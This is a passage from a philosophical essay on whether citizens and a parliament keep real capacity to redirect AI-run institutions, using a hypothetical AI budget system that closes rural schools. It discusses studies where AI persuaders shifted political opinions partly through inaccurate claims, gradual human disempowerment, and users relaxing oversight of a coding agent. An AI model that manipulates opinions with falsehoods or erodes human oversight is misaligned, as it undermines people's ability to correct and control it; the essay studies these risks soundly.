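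Ordinary apathy differs from Lehrer's aversion in how people respond to reasons. If the budget system proposed to close the hospital in the capital and turnout doubled, that would show citizens had been able to vote all along but had not thought it worth the trouble. If they stayed at home even when they learned that their own town would lose its electricity, their condition would look more like Betty's. So apathetic citizens keep their latent capacity as long as reasons they might realistically encounter could move them to act, though this does not show that they ever will.

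### Knowing what one can do

Citizens may also be apathetic because they wrongly believe that no vote can affect the AI systems. On Pettit's view, if they do not know they have the means to interfere, they are strictly speaking unable to, like the parliament that forgot its statute. But he holds that people can be under somebody's power without knowing it.

People also need to know which action will have the effect they want. Kenny observed that someone who can't see the faces of a pack of cards can, on request, pick out a card that is either red or black, but can't pick out a red one. Similarly, members of parliament might know that they can switch off any of the budget system's 200 components but not know which of them leads to school closures. They could then change the budget but prevent the closures only by luck.

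Such ignorance is more serious the longer people would need to correct it. If engineers would need three years to trace the closures to particular components, parliament's capacity to save schools through the budget system is only recoverable.

### When the system shapes what people want

People may know what they can do and have a procedure for doing it, but still not choose it because somebody has influenced what they want. The political theorist Steven Lukes called this the third dimension of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). The first two are winning open disputes and keeping certain issues from coming up for decision. Lukes argued that power can also work by shaping people's perceptions and preferences so that they have no complaint to raise.

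*Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) uses the example of the campaign to abolish the estate tax in the United States. Republicans often presented abolition as a way to help small farmers, although farm property made up only a tiny share of the property taxed and the very rich stood to gain most. Lukes and Haglund add that such influence need not be deliberate, since commercial media may narrow political debate just by doing their ordinary business.

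People's wishes can change without anyone persuading them. The philosopher Jon Elster described adaptive preferences, which people form by unconsciously adjusting their wishes to what is available, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Families in the remote districts might stop wanting a village school because they no longer expect one, and a survey would then find them content. To tell adaptation from learning, Elster suggested looking at what happens when the missing option returns. Someone who has tried both town and country life and come to prefer the town will usually keep that preference if country life becomes available again. An adaptive preference tends to reverse, so if a village school reopened and families soon wanted to keep it, their earlier contentment would have been adaptive.

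The political scientist Brian Barry's distinction between power and luck shows why this matters for steering. Lukes and Haglund report that Barry defines luck as the probability of getting what one wants without trying, and decisiveness as how much trying would raise that probability. If an AI system led citizens to want whatever it was going to do anyway, they would be extremely lucky in this sense. They would get what they wanted almost every time, but they would be no more able to get anything else.

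One objection is that every upbringing and every newspaper shapes people's wishes, so if shaped wishes did not count, nobody would ever have chosen anything. Observers also risk being wrong when they decide that other people have mistaken their own interests. A small farmer, for example, might oppose the estate tax on principle, even though he knows he would never have to pay it. Lukes and Haglund accept that judgements about power depend on moral and political views, and they think this is true of every definition of power.

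An observer can avoid part of this difficulty by looking at how people formed their wishes instead of whether the wishes are correct. Pettit counts both removing an option and misrepresenting it as interference. Gus Turyn argues that manipulation masks a person's rational abilities, so that she still has them but they do not work as they otherwise would. On either view, a citizen who has heard accurate arguments from several sides can change her mind without losing any capacity, but she is in a worse position if her only source of information about the budget system is the system itself.

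### How far AI can move opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, using 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. In the average condition, opinions moved 9.4 percentage points towards the model's side, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed.

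Tailoring arguments to the individual never added more than one point. The models were most persuasive when they packed their messages with factual claims, but about 30% of the claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive settings, compared with 16% on average.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about a non-political topic did, and AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap. But when the researchers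 limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its advantage therefore seems to come largely from how much information it can deliver.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. Participants in these studies were also poor at detecting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt lied to.

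These are large effects for a single conversation, but most of the change faded. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed participants from the later opinion experiments in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A separate follow-up detected no effect on donations.

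None of this shows that AI could control what a whole electorate wants. The participants were paid volunteers who agreed to discuss politics in writing with a stranger, and many voters would not do so. In each conversation, the AI argued for only one side, while voters in an election hear from rival campaigns, friends and family. A £1 donation is also a much smaller decision than a vote. But the experiments did not test the effects of talking to the same AI system every day for years, which might be larger or more lasting.

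The 2026 study also raises the possibility that the companies that build the most persuasive systems could decide which positions those systems argue for. If citizens get most of their political information from one company's system, and that company also runs the budget system, a vote on the budget system would be a weak check on the company. Citizens could still vote to suspend the budget system, but the company would have a great deal of influence over whether they wanted to.

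### Whose preferences to hold fixed

Researchers who measure voting power disagree about whether to take preferences into account. Suppose party A holds 50 of a parliament's 100 seats, party B holds 49 and party C holds one. A motion to suspend the budget system needs 51 votes. The Banzhaf index counts how often each party could turn a winning combination of parties into a losing one by switching its vote.

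| Parties voting yes | Votes | Parties that could defeat the motion by switching |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A, B |
| A and C | 51 | A, C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

Of the five such opportunities, A has three and B and C have one each, so their shares of the voting power are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. B has 49 times as many seats as C but no more power, because either can supply the vote A needs and the two together cannot reach 51 without A.

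The index treats every combination of votes alike, however likely it is. If C always votes with A, their combined 51 votes pass any motion A supports, and any motion A opposes fails. B can never change the result, but its share on the index is still 1/5.

In *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* (2005), Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler argue that measures of power should leave out preferences. They treat power as an ability, and what people want affects whether they use an ability but not whether they have it. Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén replied in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* (2005) that a party's power depends on how much the outcome would change if that party wanted something different, which depends partly on what the other parties want and how they would respond.

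Each side is partly right. Asking whether a group could redirect an outcome if it chose to already supposes that the group's wishes are different, so its present wishes should not count against its ability to do so. Everyone else's wishes are part of the circumstances in which the group would have to act. If the group is the whole parliament, C's loyalty to A is among the wishes that can be supposed different, and parliament has the votes to suspend the system. If the group is party B, C's loyalty is an obstacle, and B cannot suspend anything by itself, however many hypothetical votes it could win. The supplier that would withdraw the manual-control software is outside both groups, so its likely response counts in either case.

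### Conditions for a real choice

For a group to have latent capacity over an outcome within a given time, it has to meet four conditions:

- The group can make the choice. It has some way to start, and reasons that could realistically reach its members would lead enough of them to act.
- Its members know that they can act and which action would change the outcome.
- If they tried and persisted, they would usually succeed in the time available, even after everyone outside the group had responded as they actually would.
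- The system they would be redirecting does not control whether they want to redirect it.

The fourth condition is a matter of degree, because institutions always influence what people want. In the hypothetical country, an observer could start by asking where citizens learn about school closures, and whether any of those sources would still exist if parliament suspended the budget system.

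## When many people together have a capacity

The apathetic voters in the hypothetical country kept their latent capacity, assuming they could act together if they all wanted to. A person can raise her arm without coordinating with anyone, but voters who want to change the school budget have to coordinate because each of them can achieve almost nothing alone.

### Rulers depend on the ruled

An old argument suggests that a population needs only its numbers to bring down a tyrant. In the early 1550s, Étienne de La Boétie asked in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* why whole nations put up with a single tyrant. The tyrant has only one body, so he relies on his subjects to fight, spy and pay for him. La Boétie concluded that he would fall if they stopped serving him, so they don't need to attack him.

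David Hume made a similar point in the eighteenth century in *Of the First Principles of Government*. "Force is always on the side of the governed", he wrote, so rulers have only people's opinions to support them. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to persuade the soldiers he used to do it. Hume thought fear alone could not explain obedience, because one man can physically threaten only the few people within his reach. Beyond that, his power depends on what each subject thinks of him or presumes the others think.

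If this argument held as stated, every population would have unlimited unused capacity, because rulers always need somebody's cooperation and people could always redirect them by withdrawing it. No society could then fail the test of whether its people can steer, so the test would be useless. Hume's remark about what subjects presume suggests a gap in the argument. Someone who would gladly stop obeying may continue because he expects everyone else to keep obeying.

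### Three masters and a slave

A dispute about republican freedom concerns the same gap. In Pettit's theory, people dominate someone if they have an uncontrolled power to interfere in her choices, even if they never use it, as Thorvald dominates Nora. Simpson argues that this standard makes freedom impossible, because a crowd of ordinary people could always gang up on anyone.

In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) begin their reply to Simpson by distinguishing several ways in which many people can do what none of them could do alone. Consumers move prices without meaning to, by deciding what to buy. A corporation has procedures for forming common judgements and purposes, so it can act on a wide range of matters. An intermediate case is a group of people who act together for a limited purpose, such as consumers who boycott a producer. Simpson calls such a group a team.

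Lovett and Pettit reconstruct Simpson's argument in ten steps, which come down to six:

1. A person is free only if there is an outside check on anyone who has the power to interfere in her choices.
2. The state has such a power, so the people must be able to control the state.
3. In the last resort, they would do so by resisting a government that abused its position. They are not resisting now and have no routine arrangements for it, so they have this ability only as a potential team.
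4. If the people have an ability on that basis, potential teams in general have real abilities.
5. Many potential teams, including the people as a whole, could interfere with any individual whatever the law says, so they dominate that individual.
6. Only self-restraint holds them back. Since self-restraint is not an outside check, nobody can be free in Pettit's sense.

The fourth step also matters for steering, because if every potential team has real abilities, then La Boétie was right, and any large population can redirect its rulers.

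In each of three cases, a slave has three masters. Any two of them could interfere with him by acting together, but none could do so alone.

- **Coordinated masters:** two of the masters work together, and the third is benevolent.
- **Nearly coordinated masters:** one master is ready to join either of the others, but both are benevolent and refuse.
- **Uncoordinated masters:** all three are benevolent.

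Nobody disputes that the coordinated masters dominate the slave. Simpson argues that the nearly coordinated and uncoordinated masters do too. The nearly coordinated masters would interfere as soon as one of the benevolent pair had a change of heart. It would take two changes of heart for the uncoordinated masters to interfere, but the slave still has good reason to stay on friendly terms with all of them, which is a mark of domination on Pettit's own account.

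Simpson's test for a group's power resembles the conditional analysis of ability. He asks whether the members would succeed in doing something together if they all wanted to and everyone else's wishes stayed the same. He supports the test with the example of holidaymakers on a beach who could form a human chain to rescue a swimmer. If somebody shouts "Can we save him?", it would be wrong to answer no just because they haven't formed the chain yet.

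### What a team needs before it can act

Lovett and Pettit reject the fourth step. They describe a woman who jogs along the same route through a park every evening. Many people live near the route, and any two of them could overpower her, though none could do it alone. Suppose two of these neighbours each want to attack her and would be willing to do it together. Lovett and Pettit say the pair still lack the ability to attack her, because two further conditions are not met.

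One condition is common awareness of the wish. Each neighbour must know that the other wants to attack, know that the other knows this about him, and so on. The other is common awareness of a strategy, such as a time and a place on the route that each can expect the other to choose. Neither neighbour can easily find out whether the other is willing, because in a healthy society somebody who asks around for a partner in an assault is likely to end up isolated.

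People who lack these conditions are only a potential team, which might develop the capacity to act together but does not have it yet. Members of a capable team are not acting together but could do so at once if they shared the wish to. They would then know that they shared it, and they would know a way to act on it, or at least a way to meet and work one out. An actual team is already acting together, like a gang that has agreed when and where to attack.

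A team can have a capacity without using it. Lovett and Pettit imagine a Black customer entering a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers all know that if one of them tells him to leave, the rest will help force him out. They dominate him even if they let him drink his coffee in peace. In most cafés today, the customers have no such understanding about a stranger who walks in.

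Citizens can likewise be a capable team against their government. When they vote, campaign or go to court, they are an actual team. Their capacity to resist a government that attacks democracy itself depends on a shared expectation that many others would back anyone who protested. Lovett and Pettit think this expectation is realistic in countries that divide power widely and have civic groups that watch the government. It also helps if people remember and celebrate past resistance, because that gives them a plan to follow. The same habits would make it hard to mobilise the public against a random individual, because people would condemn anyone who tried. A population can therefore be a capable team for one purpose and only a potential team for another.

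Lovett and Pettit name two kinds of democracy that may fail the conditions. In one, the authorities intimidate citizens, and anyone who brings or supports a challenge can expect retaliation. In the other, people are so indifferent to politics that few would care about an abuse or join those who protested.

Apathetic citizens who lack only the wish to act could still be capable of acting together. But long indifference may also erode their expectation that others would support them, as well as weaken the organisations that turn a wish into a plan. Someone who then started to care would have no reason to think others would follow her, and the population would be unable to act together quickly even if it had good reason to.

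### Whether the reply succeeds

The reply succeeds for the purpose of judging whether people can steer. Simpson says that applying his test requires first settling whether the members of a group could coordinate, and Lovett and Pettit's two conditions explain what that involves. The conditions also account for the beach case, where the holidaymakers are a capable team because they can see the swimmer and one another, and a chain is an obvious plan. One can accept that they can save the swimmer without accepting that the joggers' neighbours can attack her.

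The reply is less convincing about teams that are one short step from readiness. Two of the uncoordinated masters might need only a five-minute conversation to agree on a plan. Lovett and Pettit concede that the masters could easily meet the conditions in such a case, and that the slave could rationally fear them. But they say he fears the probability that the masters will form an ability, and that the masters do not dominate him until they form it. This distinction makes little difference to the slave, who has the same reason to watch his words whether the masters have had their conversation or could have it this afternoon. Simpson had already objected that tying domination to actual coordination would separate it from the reasons for caring about it. Lovett and Pettit require only readiness to coordinate, which weakens his objection but does not remove it.

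The problem is serious for a theory that treats domination as all-or-nothing. It is easier to manage when we judge whether people can steer, because the answer depends on the time span. The masters lack the latent capacity to interfere within the next minute, but they have the capacity to do so within the week. The joggers' neighbours might not find each other even in a year.

Simpson raises a different difficulty with the example of a Dalit, a man the caste system treats as "untouchable", in an Indian village. Within living memory, upper-caste villagers lynched some Dalits for using a shared well. Suppose every villager has since rejected caste, and the man now draws water without worry. Simpson says the villagers still have power over him, since only their convictions hold them back. Lovett and Pettit could answer that a villager who returned to the old view would expect disapproval and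 keep quiet, so no team could form. But then the man's safety depends on what villagers believe about one another, and those beliefs could change. The reply doesn't refute Simpson's broader conclusion that people's freedom partly depends on the civic virtue of those around them.

### Discontent that nobody can see

The fear of speaking first can protect a hated government from its citizens, just as it protects the jogger from her neighbours. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Timur Kuran (1989) argues that people who dislike their government tend to hide it as long as the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. Each person who keeps quiet makes the opposition look weaker to everyone else, so a government may appear unshakeable even when most people want it gone. A minor event that makes the opposition look slightly larger can then lead growing numbers of people to oppose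 the government openly.

How quickly this happens depends on what sociologists call thresholds. A person's threshold is the number of others who must already be taking part before she will join. Granovetter (1978) observed that joining a riot becomes less risky as it grows, because the chance of arrest falls, and that people differ in how much safety they require.

Suppose that ten people live in each of two small towns, and that all of them privately want their mayor to resign.

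| | Thresholds of the ten residents | How many end up protesting |
|---|---|---|
| First town | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| Second town | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |

In the first town, the person with a threshold of zero goes to the square alone. The person with a threshold of one joins her, then the person with a threshold of two, and so on until all ten are there. In the second town, the first protester also goes out alone, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people, so she goes home. The towns differ only in one resident's threshold, which is one in the first town and two in the second. All twenty people want the same thing, so a survey they answered honestly would show no difference between the towns.

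Now suppose that people in the second town usually gather in the square on market day, and a secret ballot shows everyone that all ten residents want the mayor to go. If each resident then expects the other nine to come, even the most cautious, whose threshold is nine, will come too. Common awareness of the wish and of a strategy would turn the town into an actual team, even though everyone's threshold would stay the same.

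The first town complicates Lovett and Pettit's account. Its residents shared a wish but didn't know it, so they were not a capable team that morning. Yet by evening all ten were in the square, and the protest had created the awareness they lacked. An observer who required both conditions in advance would have wrongly concluded that morning that the residents could not act.

The revolutions in eastern Europe in 1989 surprised governments, their opponents and outside observers. One explanation is preference falsification. People who hid their discontent misled one another as well as the authorities, so even those who later took part had little idea how many others would join them. In an interview with Persuasion, an online magazine, Kuran gave other examples, including the Iranian Revolution and the Arab Spring. Weeks before the February Revolution of 1917, Lenin told an audience that he would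 not live to see the great revolution.

This gives an observer little help in deciding which quiet populations have latent capacity. Kuran points out that a revolution looks inevitable afterwards because it exposes conflicts that had been hidden. But a protest in a discontented country doesn't always grow into an uprising. In the example, the second town was just as discontented as the first, and its protest still failed. Such cascades are rare, and *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) simulates Kuran's model to look for the conditions that make them more or less likely. Public calm is therefore weak evidence for or against latent capacity. An observer would learn more by finding out whether people can safely discover what others think.

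### When rulers need people less

Being able to act together helps people only if somebody depends on what they do. Hume's sultan had to persuade his soldiers because he had no other army. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police and army. If it harms the groups they come from too badly, its police and soldiers may overthrow the government or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse an order. In democracies, tax collection and public order depend largely on people complying without being forced.

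AI systems that did this work would remove the need for persuasion. A government with automated police and weapons would still need some engineers and commanders, but far fewer people could bring it down by refusing to cooperate. If it taxed automated firms, a tax strike by ordinary citizens would also threaten it less. Every citizen of such a country might know that all the others wanted change, and know exactly when to stop work, but the strike might still achieve nothing. The citizens would meet both of Lovett and Pettit's conditions but fail the requirement that people would usually succeed if they tried.

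Even if parliament kept all its formal powers, citizens would be less able to force out leaders who refused to leave office after losing an election.

AI could also affect how people learn what others want. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state with advanced surveillance might predict unrest and stop it before it put pressure on institutions. Such a state could learn that its citizens shared a wish before they learned it from one another. In the first town, the police would visit the one person willing to go to the square alone, and the residents would never get there.

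People may lose common awareness even if nobody is monitoring them. Common awareness requires each person to know that others have learned the same thing, as people do when they watch a national broadcast or stand in a crowded square. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI intermediaries to select, interpret and personalise more of what people read and watch. Somebody who reads a summary written only for her doesn't know what others have learned, even if the summary is accurate and everyone else's contains the same facts.

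The technology could also help citizens act together. Simpson remarks that analysis of search queries, browsing records and social media posts might one day replace voting as a way to learn what people want. An honest and anonymous count of this kind could do for a country what the secret ballot did for the second town, but only if the results were public and people trusted them. A ministry or company that kept the results to itself would know more about the citizens than they knew about one another.

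### Whether people would react in time

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat society as passive. He says their feedback loops only make matters worse, and that they say too little about people who notice what is happening, organise and fight back. His historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. His recent examples include hunger strikes against AI development and the bargaining and strikes through which unions in creative industries have demanded limits on its use. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were.

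Jedlička calls the possible result a "social singularity", a sudden break in social life caused by people's expectation of very powerful AI, possibly before such AI exists. People who believe that machines are about to take over may mobilise strongly enough to change how AI develops. Public belief that AI caused a round of layoffs may then matter more than the actual cause.

The charge that Kulveit and colleagues ignore resistance is somewhat unfair. They ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and say this is not certain because companies that gain from AI can use their wealth to influence government and public opinion. But they give organised resistance much less attention than the forces that would weaken it, and Jedlička is right that a forecast should include both.

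The two arguments are partly about different questions, so both may be right. Jedlička gives reasons to think that people would come to share a wish and learn that others share it, while Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think that acting on the wish would achieve less than it used to. The Luddites were organised and their employers still needed workers, but Jedlička himself notes that such movements often had only a short-lived direct impact. A government that suppresses a revolt can also end up stronger.

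Much therefore depends on when people object. Workers who object while their employers still need them can demand protection that they could not win later. Jedlička allows that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts them, seemingly without warning. If the unrest comes after machines have replaced most workers and soldiers, people might mobilise on a huge scale and still be unable to redirect events. His examples show that societies often react to disruptive technology, but not that they will react early enough.

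### Parliament and the voters

In the hypothetical country, parliament is close to being a capable team by design, because its procedure gives members both common awareness and a strategy. A member who wants to suspend the budget system can propose a motion, members learn from the debate who supports it, and the law sets out what follows if a majority votes in favour.

The parliament can still fail to act if members hide what they think. Suppose 60 of the 100 members privately favour a suspension, but each fears looking reckless and will support a motion only after ten colleagues have done so publicly. Nobody proposes one, and every member concludes that the idea has no support. A secret vote on whether to hold a debate would reveal the majority in an afternoon. Over any period longer than an afternoon, this parliament therefore has latent capacity if some member could call for the secret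 vote and the ministry could carry out parliament's decision.

The voters are in a weaker position, because on this matter they are only a potential team. Most of them regret that the remote districts are emptying, but the schools have closed one at a time over twenty years, so there was no single event that everyone saw and knew everyone else had seen. No party has campaigned on the subject, so a voter who cares about it has nobody to vote for and little idea how many others feel the same.

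The same voters might be able to act together if the government cancelled an election. They would all hear of it on the same day, each would know that the others had heard, and they could gather outside parliament that evening. Slow drift, like the drift that empties the districts, gives people no such signal, so a population may be ready to resist a coup but unable to respond quickly to structural misalignment.

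That could change within one election cycle. A published survey could show voters that most of them want village schools to stay open, and a party could then put the issue in its programme. If somebody can run and publish the survey, and the ministry would obey a new parliament, the voters probably have latent capacity over the school map within four years, but not within a month. The remote districts have too few voters to win alone, and if automated firms pay most of the country's taxes, a strike there would put little pressure on the government. Their residents would have to persuade city voters, who may never have seen a school close.

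## Whether unused capacity counts as control

Suppose the hypothetical country's parliament meets every condition for latent capacity. A member could call a secret vote on suspending the budget system, a majority would support suspension, and the ministry still employs people who can draw up a school budget. Yet no member has called such a vote in twenty years, and the remote districts have emptied. Whether parliament controls what happens to those districts depends on whether unused capacity counts as control.

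The question is partly about words, but an observer who counts unused capacity as control will report that people still steer this country, and the government may then see nothing to fix.

### Arguments for counting it

The simplest argument that unused capacity counts as control is that controlling an outcome means being able to decide it, and people do not lose an ability by leaving it unused. If so, a parliament that could reopen the schools controls whether they stay closed. Denying this looks like Morriss's exercise fallacy, the mistake of equating a power with its use.

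One can accept the premise about abilities, at least over short periods, but reject the premise about control. A pianist on holiday can play a sonata even when she isn't playing one. Parliament may likewise be able to direct school closures even when it isn't directing them. Morriss showed that an unused ability is real, but this doesn't settle whether having it amounts to steering.

On Pettit's republican account, as Moen explains in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality* (2023), people control an interference with their lives only if safeguards force it to follow their instructions or interests. Those safeguards must also hold in a range of circumstances, including unlikely ones. A power that citizens have never needed can therefore matter, because it affects what would happen if the government turned against them.

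But on this account the power has to do some forcing. Moen points out that Pettit relies on social norms to keep citizens vigilant and ready to resist their officials, and that such norms can change. Vigilant citizens have more than latent capacity, so the reply supports counting an unused power that people keep ready, but it gives little support for counting one they have stopped thinking about.

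Another argument that control cannot require constant intervention comes from delegation. Suppose a company's board hires a manager so good that it never has to overrule her. It would be absurd to conclude that the board had lost control of the company by choosing well, or that a board that had to reverse its manager's decisions every week was firmly in control.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence on this point by examining how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. From August to December 2025, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These programmers were getting more of what they wanted, but if control were measured by counting interventions, they would have lost more than a third of it.

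The objection is that people who delegate successfully usually keep watching. By default, Claude Code then required users to approve each action. New users turned approval off completely in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving every step to monitoring the work and stepping in when something went wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, emphasising that experienced users do not intervene much more often.

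Both descriptions fit the figures, since interruptions nearly doubled but more than 90% of turns still ran without one. Interruptions are also a rough measure of control. In about a third, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because users already had the help they needed. People who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

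Delegation without close supervision works best when people can undo mistakes. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible. A programmer who notices a bad edit the next morning can restore the old version. Parliament can reopen a school, but it may not be able to bring back the families who left ten years ago. The delegation argument therefore shows that people don't have to intervene constantly, but not that they can safely stop monitoring.

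The remaining argument is that a power can affect events even when nobody uses it. The political scientist Carl Friedrich described this in the 1930s as the rule of anticipated reactions, and later gave it a chapter in *Man and His Government*. People who expect someone else to intervene change their behaviour, so the intervention doesn't take place. Sir Eyre Crowe, an official at the British Foreign Office, said that public opinion had forced the office to change its policy only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich thought Crowe had forgotten that officials discussed almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to their plans. Because they allowed for these reactions in advance, they rarely had to reverse a policy.

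In the hypothetical country, the argument would go as follows:

1. The company that supplies the budget system would like to close more rural schools, because it earns a share of the savings.
2. It holds back because it expects parliament to suspend the system if too many schools close.
3. It expects this because parliament has the power to do it.
4. Parliament's power therefore keeps schools open, although parliament never votes.

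The third step is doubtful because the supplier responds to what it believes, and its beliefs may be wrong. If closing a school would earn it 1 million and a suspension would cost it 20 million, it will hold back only if it thinks the chance of a suspension is above 5%. If twenty quiet years have persuaded it that the chance is 2%, it will close the school, even if parliament would respond the next day. It will hold back as long as it thinks the chance is 10%, even if the ministry's staff have all retired and parliament could not carry out a suspension.

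*What is arbitrary power?* (2017) raises a similar difficulty for Pettit, who gives the example of a government that responds to its citizens because it fears a revolt. If the government came to think its citizens were too timid to revolt, they would lose their control over it.

Beliefs about capacity tend to follow the facts in the long run. The supplier can find out whether the ministry still trains budget staff, and a bluff fails as soon as somebody tests it. Real capacity is therefore more dependable than reputation alone in leading others to anticipate a reaction. But even on this argument, an unused power affects the outcome only if the people who run the system take it into account.

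Anticipated reactions also don't always push events where anybody wants them to go. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Lord Grey, hesitated to say whether Britain would fight alongside France and Russia. He believed the Liberal public would react so badly to a commitment to fight that the cabinet would have to resign. Raymond Poincaré, then the French president, and others later called this hesitation a major cause of the war. The public influenced British policy, but it hardly chose the result. In the hypothetical country, a supplier that expects parliament to react to a wave of closures might close small schools one at a time. Parliament's power would then make the decline of the remote districts slower and harder to notice, but would not reverse it.

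### Arguments against counting it

A well-known example from the philosophy of free will suggests that an unused power does not explain what happens. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argues against the principle that people are morally responsible only for actions they could have avoided. He imagines that Black wants Jones to do a certain thing but prefers to stay hidden. Black is excellent at judging what Jones is about to decide, and if he saw that Jones was going to decide to do something else, he would force him to comply, perhaps with a terrible threat or by hypnosis. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

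Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt thinks he is still fully responsible, because this fact "played no role at all in leading him to act as he did". If we look at Black instead of Jones, the example gives an argument against counting unused capacity:

1. Whoever controls an outcome is part of the explanation of why it happened.
2. Black's power is no part of the explanation of what Jones did, since Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons without it.
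3. Black therefore did not control what Jones did.

The same reasoning applies to parliament. Provided the supplier took no account of parliament, the same schools would have closed on the same days even if parliament had never had the power to suspend the budget system.

That proviso is hard to check. In an earlier example of Frankfurt's, Jones has already decided to do something when somebody threatens him with a harsh penalty unless he does it. He might panic and act only out of fear, or he might act on his original reasons, although the threat would have been enough without them. Frankfurt admits that it would be very difficult for anyone to know which happened. Similarly, a supplier might keep a rural school open because it fears parliament or because the school is cheap to run. Parliament's power explains the outcome only in the first case, but the school's accounts would look the same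 in both.

One objection is that Black does seem to control Jones. Frankfurt himself says it is not up to Jones what action he performs. Jones acted for his own reasons, but he would have done the same thing even if he had wavered, because Black was ready to intervene. In *Responsibility and Control* (1982), the philosopher John Martin Fischer agrees with Frankfurt that responsibility does not require control. If they are right, Jones may be responsible for an action that Black controlled, and the first premise is too strong.

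This objection supports the claim that Black has control more strongly than the claim that parliament does. Black has a particular action in mind, watches Jones closely and would step in at once, so he has standby control. Parliament had no view about rural schools and was not watching them. Its power neither explained the closures nor guaranteed that they would match anything its members wanted.

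Black also needs a warning. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch before he chooses one option and never before he chooses the other. Uzquiano, in *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, describes a common reply known as the "flicker of freedom": Jones could have avoided giving the sign that triggers Black's intervention, so he had a small alternative. The reply is meant to defend the principle that Frankfurt attacked, but the warning also matters for steering, because people standing by must get it early enough to act. When a district is slowly emptying, there may be no such warning, since each closure looks like a local decision about one small school.

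Some philosophers reject Frankfurt's argument altogether. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* calls it a bad argument for compatibilism, the view that free will is compatible with determinism, even though its author is a compatibilist. The paper argues that the case of Black gives people no good reason to give up the ordinary belief that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. The argument about parliament does not depend on who is right, because it needs only the claim that Black's power does not explain why Jones acted, whether or not Jones is responsible.

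The fate of the remote districts suggests another argument against counting unused capacity as control. Most citizens regret what happened, and parliament could have stopped it at any time in twenty years. If unused capacity is control, people steered throughout and reached an outcome they did not want, but it seems more natural to say that nobody was steering.

The usual reply is that we should judge control separately from outcomes. A driver can be in full control of her car and still drive to the wrong town. If a society failed the test of control whenever things went badly, the test would only measure outcomes.

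Separate verdicts are necessary, but they do not show that parliament was in control. One test of control is whether the outcome would have changed if people had wanted something else. The driver would have turned if she had wanted to go elsewhere. Likewise, if parliament had debated the school map ten years ago and voted, unwisely, to let the remote schools close, it would have controlled a bad outcome, because members who wanted to keep the schools would have voted the other way. In the country as described, people came to regret the closures, but the closures continued at the same pace. A stronger wish might have led to a vote, but that concerns what people could have done, and the wishes they actually had made no difference.

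Capacity does matter when assigning blame, because a parliament has to answer for letting the schools close only if it could have saved them. An observer should therefore judge separately whether the outcome was good, whether people directed it and whether they could have changed it. Using "control" for both of the last two hides the difference between a parliament that chose to close the schools and one that could have saved them but never considered the matter.

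Some writing on AI risk appears to settle the dispute by defining passive loss of control as a failure to exercise oversight. Under that definition, a society could passively lose control while keeping all its legal powers and trained officials, so capacity alone would not be enough for control.

However, under Bengio and colleagues' general definition, which depends on whether people can regain control, the answer is the opposite. A definition therefore can't settle the matter. There is still good reason to worry about passive loss of control, because people who have stopped overseeing a system will not know when to use their power over it, and may have lost that power by the time they need it. Judging how likely that is requires evidence about how abilities and institutions decay.

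Since standing by is also a form of oversight, the definition of passive loss counts only against a parliament that has stopped looking.

### Four combinations of capacity and exercise

So far we have assumed that people who exercise control also have the capacity for it. In practice, officials may carry out the formal steps of control without being able to change the outcome as they want. The table gives an example of each combination of capacity and exercise in the hypothetical country.

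| | What people do about school closures | What happens when most of them want to keep the last school in a district |
|---|---|---|
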